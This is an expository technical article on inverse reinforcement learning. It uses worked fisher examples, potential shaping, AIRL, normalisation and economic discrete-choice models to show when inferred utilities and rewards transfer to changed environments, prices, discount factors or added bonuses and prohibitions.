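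Estimating the probability that a real fisher would switch to a₂ would require evidence about which utilities fishers tend to have, so the 4% is not that probability. But in both examples, both routes get a positive share under any distribution that gives some probability to every region of possible increments. This is because a utility that clearly favours one route still favours it after any small enough adjustment.

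### The cost of the wrong route

After the fish move, a fisher who takes a₁ when a₂ is better loses

0.05Δ₃ − 0.45Δ₁ − 0.20Δ₂.

This loss is largest, approaching 0.10, when almost all of the rise of 2 lies in Δ₃. If she takes a₂ when a₁ is better, the signs are reversed. Her behaviour in the source requires Δ₃ ≥ Δ₁, so the loss cannot exceed 0.40. It approaches 0.40 if, for instance, nearly all of the rise lies in Δ₂ or the rise is split equally between Δ₁ and Δ₃.

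At the new prices, a₁ falls furthest behind a₂ when nearly all of the rise in U lies between returns of 0.5 and 1. Route a₁ is then worth 1.0 and a₂ is worth 1.8. Route a₂ falls furthest behind when U(0.5) is close to 0, U(1) is 0.4 and U(1.5) is close to 2. It is then worth 0.36, and a₁ is worth 1.0.

The table adds average losses under the uniform distribution over the increments.

| Route taken in the target | Share of fitting utilities for which it is wrong | Average loss when wrong | Average loss over all fitting utilities | Largest loss |
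|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved fish, a₁ | 4% | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Moved fish, a₂ | 96% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| New prices, a₁ | 71% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| New prices, a₂ | 29% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

Moving the fish causes a fairly mild problem. Route a₁ is wrong under few of the fitting utilities, and even in the worst case it falls only 0.10 short of the best route, on a scale from 0 to 2. An observer who plans with a fitting utility picked at random will usually choose a₁, and will usually be right or nearly right. The main risk is that the observer picks one of the few utilities under which a₂ is the best route.

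The price change is much worse, although the utilities in Lazzati and Metelli's proof suggest the opposite. Confusing those two utilities causes a loss of at most 0.08. Over the whole feasible set, the largest loss is eight times as large for a₂ and ten times as large for a₁, and neither route is safe.

Comparisons like these depend on how one scales the utilities. Losses under different utilities are comparable only because the model gives all the utilities the same endpoints. If each loss is instead measured as a fraction of the best expected utility available, the largest loss at the new prices is 44% for a₁ and 64% for a₂, so a₂ now has the worse worst case. For the moved fish, the largest loss is 17% for a₁ and 40% for a₂, so the change of measure doesn't alter the order.

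The fixed endpoints also keep the largest losses finite. Reward functions have no such endpoints in the usual formulation of IRL, and Lazzati and Metelli show that the worst-case loss can then be infinite for every policy unless the observer bounds the rewards.

### Planning where nothing has changed

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a fitting utility can be unsafe even in the source itself, where it makes the expert's policy optimal.

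Suppose the fisher has three routes, none of which pays anything on the first day. Route a₁ leads to a ground worth 0.5. Route a₂ leads to a ground worth 1 with probability 0.09 and otherwise to empty water. Route a₃ always leads to empty water. She takes a₁, and the observer considers two utilities:

| Utility function | U(0.5) | U(1) | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Value of a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
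| U₁ | 0.1 | 1.111… | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| U₂ | 1.099 | 1.1 | 1.099 | 0.099 | 0 |

Both utilities fit the expert's behaviour. But U₁ rates a₁ and a₂ equally, so an observer who plans with it may pick a₂. If U₂ is her true utility, that choice loses her 1, half the scale, in the same environment where the observer watched her do better.

The proof also covers policies that are only nearly optimal under U₁. If the observer's plan takes a₃ with probability α and a₂ otherwise, it loses 0.1α under U₁ and 1 + 0.099α under U₂. With a small enough α, the plan can be arbitrarily close to optimal under U₁ and still lose at least 1 under U₂.

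All of this depends on the tie. If a fitting utility makes a₁ strictly better than the other routes, every optimal plan under that utility takes a₁, and the fisher loses nothing. Lowering U₁(1) to 1.1 is enough, because a₂ is then worth 0.099. But that is only 0.001 less than a₁, so an observer whose planning is accurate to within 0.01 could still choose a₂.

Such near-ties are uncommon here. With uniformly distributed increments, a₂ comes within 0.01 of a₁ for only about 1% of the fitting utilities. But for about a fifth of them, she would lose at least 1 by choosing a₂. A loss that large therefore requires a rare inferred utility, but the true utility need not be unusual.

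#### Copying the expert

Lazzati and Metelli mention that if the environment is unchanged, the observer can copy the expert without inferring a utility, which is called behavioural cloning. Expected utility depends only on the return distribution, so an exact copy does as well as the expert whatever the true utility is. In the example, the observer only has to send the fisher along a₁.

Copying the expert is harder in longer problems, because the expert's actions may depend on the reward earned so far. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-stage environment in which every policy that ignores this running total has a return distribution at a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.5 from the expert's. They address this by recording how often the expert takes each action for a given state, stage and rounded running total, then acting with the same frequencies.

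One experiment compared cloning that tracks the running total with ordinary cloning, which doesn't, in 50 randomly generated environments with two states, two actions and five stages. After 10,000 observed runs, the average distance from the expert's return distribution was 0.005 with the running total and 0.068 without it. Ordinary cloning had already reached 0.072 after 300 runs, so more data hardly helped it. When the experts ignored the running total, ordinary cloning did slightly better, at 0.003 against 0.004.

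A small distance means a small loss unless the true utility is very steep. If the utility never rises by more than L per unit of return, a copy at distance ε loses at most Lε. In the example with the moved fish, the first utility rises by 1.97 between returns of 0.75 and 1, so a distance of 0.005 could mean a loss of about 0.04.

Copying can also need a great deal of data. In environments with 300 states and five actions, the method was still at a distance of 0.166 after 10,000 runs. An observer who knows the transition model can do better by estimating only the expert's return distribution and then computing a policy that reproduces it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of runs sufficient for this does not grow with the number of states or actions. In the same environments, the estimated return distribution was off by 0.008 after 10,000 runs.

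### Valuing what the expert did not do

Copying the expert doesn't tell an observer how good another policy would be for the expert. Lazzati and Metelli show that fitting utilities can also value the same policy very differently, even when the environment doesn't change. Suppose three routes lead with certainty to returns of 0, 1 and 2, and the expert takes the one that returns 2. Every increasing utility fits that choice, but the value of the middle route is U(1), which could be 0.1 under one fitting utility and 1.1 under another.

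Because the endpoints are fixed, the first utility makes a certain return of 1 exactly as good as a 5% chance of 2 and otherwise nothing, while the second makes it as good as a 55% chance. An observer would therefore draw very different conclusions from the two utilities about what risk the expert would accept to avoid the middle route.

Lazzati and Metelli measure the disagreement by the largest difference in expected utility over all policies. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) introduced the corresponding distance for reward functions in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* The largest difference in expected utility is 1 here, but it could be nearly 2 for other pairs of fitting utilities, since U(1) can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Two values of U(1) drawn uniformly from that range differ by ⅔ on average, and by at least 1 a quarter of the time.

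This kind of disagreement can arise without a tie or an odd utility, but it does not by itself lead to a bad choice. Zhao and colleagues prove, under an additional condition, that a small distance between two reward functions guarantees a small loss from planning with the wrong one. A large distance, however, can still come with a small loss. Both utilities in the example rank the three routes in the same order, so an observer who plans with either sends the expert along the best one. The utilities would lead to different choices if the expert had to choose between the middle route and an even chance of 2 or nothing, which is worth 1 under both.

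## Do the reward functions recovered by inverse reinforcement learning fail in the same way?

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually assumes the expert is risk-neutral and infers the reward function. Like inferred utilities, inferred reward functions can fail when the transition model changes. But the observer's uncertainty is often about which step of a run the reward comes from, rather than how much each return is worth to the expert.

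### The swap example

A risk-neutral fisher can take route a₁ to harbour A or route a₂ to harbour B. The trip along a₁ earns her 1, and nothing else earns or costs her anything, so she takes a₁. An observer who knows none of these amounts infers a different reward function, under which the trip along a₂ earns 3 and landing at B costs 3.

| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Route a₁ | 1 | 1 |
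| Route a₂ | 0 | 3 |
| Harbour A | 0 | 0 |
| Harbour B | 0 | −3 |

Later the currents change, so that a₁ leads to B and a₂ leads to A. With a discount factor of 1, meaning that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the returns are:

| | True return | Alternative return |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ in the source, ending at A | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ in the source, ending at B | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ in the target, ending at B | 1 | −2 |
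| a₂ in the target, ending at A | 0 | 3 |

The alternative adds 3 to the fisher's reward for taking a₂ and takes it back at harbour B. As long as a₂ leads to B, the bonus and the deduction cancel. After the swap, a₂ leads to A, where she would keep the bonus, and a₁ leads to B, where she would face the deduction without having received the bonus. An observer who plans with the alternative therefore sends her along a₂, and she loses all of the 1 she could have earned.

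The fisher's choice in the source implies only that

[r(a₁) − r(a₂)] + [r(A) − r(B)] ≥ 0.

The first bracket is the advantage of the route, and the second is the advantage of the harbour. After the swap, a₁ is optimal if

[r(a₁) − r(a₂)] − [r(A) − r(B)] ≥ 0.

Her behaviour limits the sum of the two advantages, but the new choice depends on their difference. The observer can't tell whether she took a₁ because she valued the route or because she wanted to get to A.

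Limiting all rewards to between 0 and 1, as Lazzati and Metelli's model does, would not solve the problem. If the rewards are ⅓ for a₁, 1 for a₂, 1 for A and 0 for B, a₁ is again the better route before the swap (a total reward of 1⅓ against 1) and the worse one after it (⅓ against 2).

### Potential shaping

The loan is an instance of potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward function r with

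r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In the example, γ is 1, Φ(B) is 3, and the potential is 0 everywhere else, including after the run has ended. The agent receives the expected potential of each state on the way in and gives the potential back on the way out. On average these additions cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

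As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) recount in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the optimal policy, whatever the potential function Φ is. They also proved that no other class of changes to the reward function is guaranteed to have this property unless one knows the transition model. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour therefore can't, in general, distinguish the true reward function from a shaped one.

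The trouble comes from the term E[Φ(s′)], because it depends on the transition model. The observer has computed r̂ with the source's transition model p and uses it under the target's model p′. By shaping r̂ back under p′, one finds that it ranks policies in the target exactly as

r(s,a) + γ·( E_p[Φ(s′)] − E_p′[Φ(s′)] )

does. In the swap example, the added term is −3 for a₁ and +3 for a₂, which gives the returns of −2 and 3 in the table. The term is zero for any action whose next-state probabilities stay the same. It also does no harm if every policy collects the same amount of it. For instance, both routes might lead into the same final stretch of water, with only that stretch changing.

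Even a tiny change in the transition model can be harmful, because the potential can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that a₁ still leads to A, but a₂ now leads to A with probability 0.01 and otherwise to B. If the inferred reward adds c for taking a₂ and subtracts c at B, then a₂ is worth 0.01c on average. Every value of c fits the fisher's behaviour in the source, but if c is above 100, a₂ looks better than a₁ in the target.

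#### Experts who sometimes choose the worse action

A soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, reveals more than a perfect one. If the fisher's bonus has a weight of 1, she takes a₁ about 73% of the time, and the observer can work out from this frequency that a₁ is better by exactly 1. That rules out the version with rewards between 0 and 1, in which a₁ is better by only ⅓.

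It doesn't rule out the loan, under which a₁ is also better by exactly 1 in the source. After the swap, she would still take a₁ 73% of the time, but an observer who assumed the loan would expect her to do so less than 1% of the time. More data from the source would only confirm that she takes a₁ 73% of the time there.

### Skalse and Abate's theorems

The swap is one example of a harmful change. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that there can be no guarantee that most changes are harmless when the reward function can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action.

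This generality makes potential shaping safe. If the fisher receives her advance for moving to B, instead of for taking a₂, then after the routes swap she receives it for whichever action takes her to B. Shaping that uses the actual next state, instead of an average over possible next states, leaves the optimal policies unchanged under every transition model.

But it introduces another ambiguity, because an expert who maximises expected return cares only about the average reward for each state and action. Two reward functions with the same averages lead to the same behaviour, even if they assign different rewards to the possible next states. Skalse and Abate call this difference S′-redistribution.

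They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it moves right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability ⅓, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for every move with a rightward component. Another gives 2 for diagonal moves to the right but −1 for a move straight to the right. Both reverse the signs for leftward moves and give 0 for moves straight up or down. Trying to go right has an average reward of 1 under both functions, since (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1. Trying to go left averages −1, and trying to go up or down averages 0. If the grid stops being slippery, the first function still rewards going right, but the second now rewards going left.

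#### Changes in the transition model

The first theorem applies to every model of behaviour that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. The optimal expert, the soft-optimal expert, and the Boltzmann-rational expert, whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's value, are three standard examples. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any such model of behaviour and any two different transition models, some pair of reward functions leads to the same behaviour under the first transition model but to different optimal policies under the second. This holds even if the transition models differ in only one state and by an arbitrarily small amount.

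Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the greatest possible difference. For example, a reward function and its negative are at a distance of 1 unless all policies are equally good. A second theorem shows that, under the same conditions as before, the reward functions that fit any given behaviour include pairs whose distance in the target is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

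Some changes in the transition model left one policy optimal under every utility that fitted the fisher's behaviour, but with reward functions this general, no change leaves one policy optimal under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

The theorems concern what the observer can guarantee, so they don't imply that a particular method will pick a bad reward function. They also depend on the class of reward functions. If the reward depends only on the state and action, as in the standard model, S′-redistribution is impossible, because two different functions of this kind can't have the same averages. Skalse and Abate point out that the two theorems no longer apply in this case. But potential shaping through the average next state remains possible, and it caused the failure in the swap example.

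An observer who is mistaken about the source's transition model faces a related problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, with the general reward functions, even a small mistake can give the inferred reward function the wrong optimal policies, whatever transition model it is then used with, including the source's.

A recovered reward function can also fail in the source environment, even when the observer knows the transition model there. If the expert is optimal but doesn't show every optimal action, some reward functions that fit its behaviour have different optimal policies from the true one. Ties caused the same problem for utilities.

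#### Changes in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove matching theorems for an agent who discounts later rewards differently from the expert. These theorems apply to every model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which again includes the three standard ones. The only condition on the environment is that the action affects where the agent goes next in at least one state.

Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or go through a halfway state and earn nothing. An expert with a discount factor of 0.95 goes straight there. An alternative reward function adds 28.5 for moving to the halfway state and subtracts 30 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty for leaving is equivalent to exactly 28.5 at the start, so the detour is still worth 0 and the expert's choice is still optimal. At 0.9, the penalty is equivalent to only 27,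 so the detour is worth 1.5 and beats the direct route.

Here, too, a larger loan can make up for a smaller change in the discount factor. The theorems no longer apply if we restrict the reward functions enough to rule out shaping, for example to functions that reward only a single transition. This restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it and the observer's method always returns a function that satisfies it too.

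### Rewards that depend on the state alone

The best-known restriction allows the reward to depend on the current state but not on the action. Fu and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as part of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In AIRL, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to act so that the classifier can't tell them apart. The classifier scores a step from state s to state s′ by

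g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb any potential shaping, and Fu and colleagues keep only g as the reward. If the score can instead be any function of the state and action, it converges to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. An agent that maximises this score in a new environment is largely rewarded for copying what the expert did in the old one.

In randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward function up to a constant, and its optimal policy was still the best one under a new transition model. The version that allowed rewards to depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random.

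In a second test, an agent learned a reward function in a maze where the expert had to go left around a wall, but in the target maze the opening was on the right. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal, because the other methods had learned to reward the old path, which was now blocked. In the third test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had to run forwards. With the state-only reward it learned to crawl and scored 130, while a policy copied from the intact robot scored −59. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316, so transfer was far from complete.

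#### When the restriction works

The true reward function must itself depend only on the state. In the swap example it doesn't, because the fisher earns 1 for taking a₁. An observer who assumes a state-only reward has to attribute her choice to the harbours and concludes that A is worth more than B. After the swap, this observer wrongly sends her along a₂. The observer can't detect the error from the behaviour in the source, because the state-only explanation fits it perfectly.

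Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance even when the environment doesn't change. On a standard task with a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while the version that allowed action-dependent rewards scored 1,840, about the same as the expert.

Whether a recovered reward transfers also depends on the environment in which the expert was observed. Suppose a boat alternates between a day in harbour and a day at sea, whatever the fisher does. An extra reward of 5 for every harbour day then has no effect on her behaviour, because every policy collects it equally often. If the boat can later stay in harbour for several days in a row, an agent that plans with this extra reward may never leave.

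Fu and colleagues exclude such cases with their decomposability condition, which requires every pair of states to be linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Harbour states and sea states fail the condition because no state leads to both kinds. According to Fu and colleagues' theorem, if the condition is met and the true reward depends only on the state, any state-only reward function that explains a soft-optimal expert transfers to every transition model.

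The proof is sound for deterministic transitions but has a gap when transitions are random. Two state-only reward functions lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour if

r̂(s) = r(s) + γ·E[f(s′)] − f(s)

for some function f. Since neither reward depends on the action, E[f(s′)] must be the same for every action available in s. If transitions are deterministic, f must therefore have the same value at all states that can follow s. The links then extend this from state to state until f is constant, so r̂ and r differ only by a constant. If transitions are random, only the averages of f have to be equal, and f itself can vary.

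For example, suppose a fisher moves among three grounds. Wherever she is, action a₁ takes her to the first with probability ½ and to each of the others with probability ¼. Action a₂ takes her to the second with probability ½ and to each of the others with probability ¼. All three grounds are linked, but she reaches the third with probability ¼ whatever she does, so an observer can't learn its value from her behaviour. If she could later choose to go there, the observer wouldn't know whether she should. The observer needs the actions to differ in enough ways that only a constant f has the same average under all the actions in each state.

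#### Large random environments

Later work found the transfer less reliable than these first experiments suggested. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, say AIRL has had "limited success" at transferring rewards, and instead learn from two or more versions of a task. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several other studies with poor results, but argue that the framework did not cause them.

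They replace the decomposability condition with one on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. The condition is that P − I has rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. This means that if a function's expected value at the next step equals its current value in every state, the function is constant.

An observer often doesn't know P, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, with all possible next-state distributions equally likely. They use random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large random matrices, to show that one singular value of P − I is exactly 0 and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. The condition therefore holds with high probability. They obtain similar results when the observer knows a little more, such as where some obstacles are. They therefore attribute the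 poor transfer to unstable training and recommend using different learning algorithms for the source and the target.

However, the rank condition is not sufficient by itself. The three-ground example satisfies it, since P − I has rank 2, but the value of the third ground is still unknown. P describes only where the expert's policy leads, but the observer needs to know how the available actions differ.

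Their optimism may still be justified for randomly generated environments. If each action's next-state probabilities were drawn independently, the actions would almost surely differ in all the ways the observer needs. But in a maze or a harbour, however many states there are, each state leads to only a few others, and some things happen whatever the agent does.

### Choosing one reward function by convention

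Another common way to get a single answer is to fix some of the rewards in advance, which is called a normalisation. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version for soft-optimal experts. The analyst chooses an anchor policy and a number for each state, and requires the average reward in that state under the anchor policy to equal the number. A simple case sets the reward of one action in each state to zero.

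In the swap example, the analyst could set the rewards for a₂, A and B to zero. Since the fisher takes a₁ 73% of the time, the reward for a₁ must then be 1, which gives the true reward function. But if the loan had been real, she would have behaved the same way, and the same normalisation would have given the same rewards. In that case, after the swap, the analyst would have sent her along a₁, for a return of −2 instead of 3.

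This kind of normalisation is harmless in the source, where all the candidate reward functions predict the same behaviour. In the target, their predictions can differ, and the observer has no evidence for the one that the normalisation selects. Hao and colleagues write that the anchor policy "only selects one reward from an equivalence class".

After this choice, the obvious method is to estimate the normalised reward function from the source and then plan with it in the target as if it were known exactly. Any error in the estimate then carries over to the plan roughly in proportion. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the proportional part and leaves terms that shrink with the square of the error. An error of 0.1 in the source would then contribute something on the order of 0.01. Other errors caused by limited data remain. Experiments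 in a sepsis treatment simulator supported the theoretical comparison.

This helps an observer with little data, but it doesn't reduce the ambiguity. Hao and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, both methods arrive at the same solution, the one for the normalised reward function. Their regret bounds are also relative to that function. If the normalisation is wrong for the expert, the better method still arrives at the wrong answer, though it needs less data to do so.

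### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to infer the costs and profits behind decisions such as a firm's entry into a market. Each period, an agent chooses one of a few actions and receives a payoff that depends on the state and action, plus a random shock that the researcher can't see. If the shocks follow a standard distribution, the agent behaves like a soft-optimal expert.

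*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) explains the ambiguity by counting. With A actions and X states, the model has A·X unknown payoffs, but the observed choice probabilities provide only (A − 1)·X independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state, the same as in a potential.

A counterfactual, meaning a prediction for changed circumstances, is identified if every payoff function that fits the data leads to the same predicted behaviour. Earlier papers had shown that behaviour is identified when known amounts are added to the payoffs, but generally not when the transition model changes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive exact conditions for identification under almost any change, and researchers can check these conditions using data on the transitions.

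They also find that assumptions about the form of the payoffs can help. Several published studies predict what would happen if market conditions became more volatile or had a different long-run average, both of which are changes in the transition model. These predictions are not identified without such assumptions. Most of them are identified under the assumptions that these studies typically make, but they are then only as credible as those assumptions.

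#### What a wrong normalisation can do

Economists have also studied the effects of normalising. In a typical entry model, a firm pays a cost to enter a market and receives a scrap value for its equipment when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on either, so they often set the scrap value to zero. This makes entry look less attractive than it is. The model still fits all the observed choices, but only with a low, or even negative, estimated entry cost.

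A government subsidy that covers a fixed percentage of the entry cost makes entry cheaper. But if the estimated entry cost is negative, reducing it by that percentage makes entry look less attractive. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the predicted effect of such a subsidy can have the wrong sign.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues find a similar problem in real data on American farmland. An earlier study of how landowners choose between crops and other uses had assumed that some of the costs of switching were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land resale prices, which they treated as a measure of owners' expected long-run earnings from a field. They used these data to test the assumption and rejected it. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, which is identified, but they predicted changes in opposite directions when the cost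 of replanting rose, as it might under a tax on fertiliser.

The resale prices helped because they were a different kind of evidence. Choices alone couldn't have exposed the mistake, since both sets of costs explained them equally well. (The test does depend on further assumptions about how the land market works.)

When such evidence is missing, researchers can report the range of predictions consistent with the observed choices. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) computes the lowest and highest value of an outcome over all payoff functions that fit the choices and satisfy some mild restrictions, such as positive entry costs. The paper applies this method to a 2007 study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of entering export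 markets gave the lowest. That ranking held under weaker assumptions than the 2007 study's, as long as the scrap value was the same in every state. Without that condition, entry subsidies could give the highest net return.

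## What happens when a known bonus, cost or prohibition is added to an inferred reward?

A port authority might pay fishers to use one route, tax another or close a third, while the sea stays the same. Here the observer knows only the change in reward and has to add it to a reward function inferred from behaviour, whereas when the price of fish changed, the observer knew the whole reward function before and after. This usually fails if the expert always takes the best action, but it works for every addition and every prohibition if the expert is soft-optimal and the observer knows how strongly the expert favours randomness.

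### An expert who always takes the best action

A fisher always takes route a₁, worth 1 to her, over route a₂, worth 0. A reward function ten times as large fits her behaviour equally well, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best. The port authority then offers a bonus of 2 for taking a₂.

| Reward for a₁ | Value of a₂ with the bonus | Better route | Loss from taking the other |
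|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | a₂ | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | a₁ | 8 |

Whatever the bonus on a₂, some reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour favour a₁ and others favour a₂. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if each state has one best action, that action's reward could be any positive number while all other rewards are zero. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the expert reveals which action has the highest expected value but not by how much.

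The expert's old policy stays optimal after an addition to the reward if it would also be optimal for the addition alone. It then does at least as well as every alternative on both parts of the reward, and so on their sum. A bonus on a₁ or a penalty on a₂ meets this condition. If an addition doesn't meet it, the old policy is not optimal whenever the expert's own rewards are small enough.

The effect of a prohibition doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it can depend on other things the expert's behaviour didn't reveal. Closing a₂ is harmless, because the fisher didn't use it. But suppose there is a third route and the port closes a₁. Her behaviour is consistent with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the three routes, and also with 3, 1 and 2, so the observer doesn't know which of the two remaining routes she should take.

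Lazzati and Metelli consider a more general restriction, in which a policy's expected total cost must stay within a budget. Suppose a₁ uses four units of fuel, a₂ two and a₃ none, and the fisher may use two units per trip on average. She can take a₂ on every trip, or toss a coin each time between a₁ and a₃. If a₁ is worth 1 and a₃ is worth 0, taking a₂ is better only if it is worth more than ½. To predict her choice, an observer would therefore need to know how far apart the routes are in value, as well as how she ranks them.

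### A soft-optimal expert

A soft-optimal expert reveals those sizes because she takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value and λ, the temperature, is the weight on the bonus for randomness. In the swap example, with λ = 1, the fisher took a₁ 73% of the time because it was better by 1. Adding 2 to a₂ makes a₂ better by 1, so the observer can predict that she will take a₂ 73% of the time.

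In longer problems, an action's value also includes what comes later, and the observer can't separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that if the observer knows λ, the discount factor γ, the transition model and the expert's policy π in every state, the fitting reward functions are exactly

r̂(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. Any two of them differ only by potential shaping, which caused the failures under changed transition models.

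Here it is harmless, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the potential Φ(s₁) of the starting state. For every policy π′ and every known addition g,

J^π′(r̂ + g) = J^π′(r + g) − Φ(s₁),

where J^π′ is now the expected discounted return. The policies therefore keep their order, even if a prohibition or a budget removes some of them. This holds only as long as the transition model and the discount factor stay the same.

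The S′-redistribution that Skalse and Abate describe is harmless here too, since it matters only when the transition model changes.

#### Planning with the logarithm of the policy

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ times the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Suppose a soft-optimal fisher with λ = 1 first chooses between a northern and a southern ground. In the north she then chooses between a net and a line, and in the south she has only one way to fish. The observer sees how often she makes each choice, but not the returns in the last column.

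| Plan | How often she follows it | Logarithm | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with a net | 66.5% | −0.41 | 2 |
| North, with a line | 9.0% | −2.41 | 0 |
| South | 24.5% | −1.41 | 1 |

The logarithms of the fisher's choice probabilities are the true returns minus 2.41, so if the port bans nets, the observer can see that she should go south. Someone who noticed only that she goes north three times out of four, and kept sending her there with a line, would reduce her return by 1.

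In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, this logarithm was a poor reward to use with a new transition model, but it works well when the only change is a known amount added to the reward.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the new soft-optimal policy follows from the old policy and the change in reward, so the original reward need not be inferred. The agent maximises only the change in reward, with a penalty for departing from the old policy in place of the bonus for randomness. For a single choice, the new probabilities are the old ones multiplied by e^(g/λ) and rescaled to sum to 1, where g is the change in each option's reward and λ is the weight on the penalty.

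### Why the observer must know the temperature

The expert's action frequencies determine only the rewards divided by λ, up to shaping. Taking a₁ 73% of the time fits an advantage of 1 with λ = 1, but also an advantage of 10 with λ = 10. These are the two cases in the first table, so the observer again can't tell whether a bonus of 2 should change the fisher's route. Lazzati and Metelli's feasible set for soft-optimal experts allows any positive λ, so it contains both.

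Prohibitions and budgets are safe to add even if λ is unknown, because rescaling the whole reward function doesn't change how it ranks policies. In the example with the nets, the true returns might be 20, 0 and 10 instead of 2, 0 and 1, but she should go south either way.

Designers who adapt a trained policy to extra requirements may not know the policy's temperature. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add the new reward to a multiple of the old policy's log-probabilities. The correct multiple depends on the old policy's temperature, so they tune the multiple instead. They show that a common way of fine-tuning language models, which penalises departures from the original model, is a special case. This method maximises the sum of the old and new rewards if the original model was soft-optimal at the same temperature. Tuning the multiple can produce the behaviour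 a designer wants, but the result then reflects the designer's view of how much the old task matters.

A correct value of λ also isn't enough if the randomness has another source. Suppose the fisher always tries to take the better route but ends up on the other one 27% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer then can't infer the size of her preference from how often she takes each route. If the observer treats her as soft-optimal with λ = 1, he will infer an advantage of 1 for a₁ and send her along a₂ for the bonus. If the true advantage is 10, she ends up 8 worse off.

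#### The discount factor and rare actions

The discount factor also matters because a known bonus may arrive some time after the action that earns it. Suppose a₁ is better by 1 and the port pays 1.2 one period after the fisher takes a₂. The bonus is worth 1.14 if the discount factor is 0.95 and 0.96 if it is 0.8, so she should switch to a₂ only in the first case. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not determine the discount factor without additional restrictions, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts.

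The requirement that the expert visit every state is less demanding than it looks. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in addition to the ambiguity from shaping, the reward can take any value in states the expert never visits. But a soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, so with the same starting state and transition model, no other policy can reach those states either. They matter only if the new task starts in a different state.

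Rare actions are a bigger practical difficulty. With λ = 1, an expert takes an action that is worse by 10 about once in 22,000 choices. An observer who has seen 1,000 choices has probably never seen that action. They can conclude little more than that it is worse by at least roughly 6, so they can't tell whether a bonus of 8 would make it the best choice.

### Known payments in economics

Known additions are also safe in dynamic discrete choice models, a result that Kalouptsidi and colleagues trace back to 2010. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) point out in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* that the usual data do not separate a firm's entry cost and scrap value from its fixed cost. Researchers therefore usually set one of the three to zero, and it doesn't matter which one for known additions.

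Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm whose true entry cost is 9. When demand is low, the firm enters the market with probability 73.0%. They compare a subsidy of 0.9 with a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost, which is the same amount in the true model.

| Model | Entry cost | Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry with a 10% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
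| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

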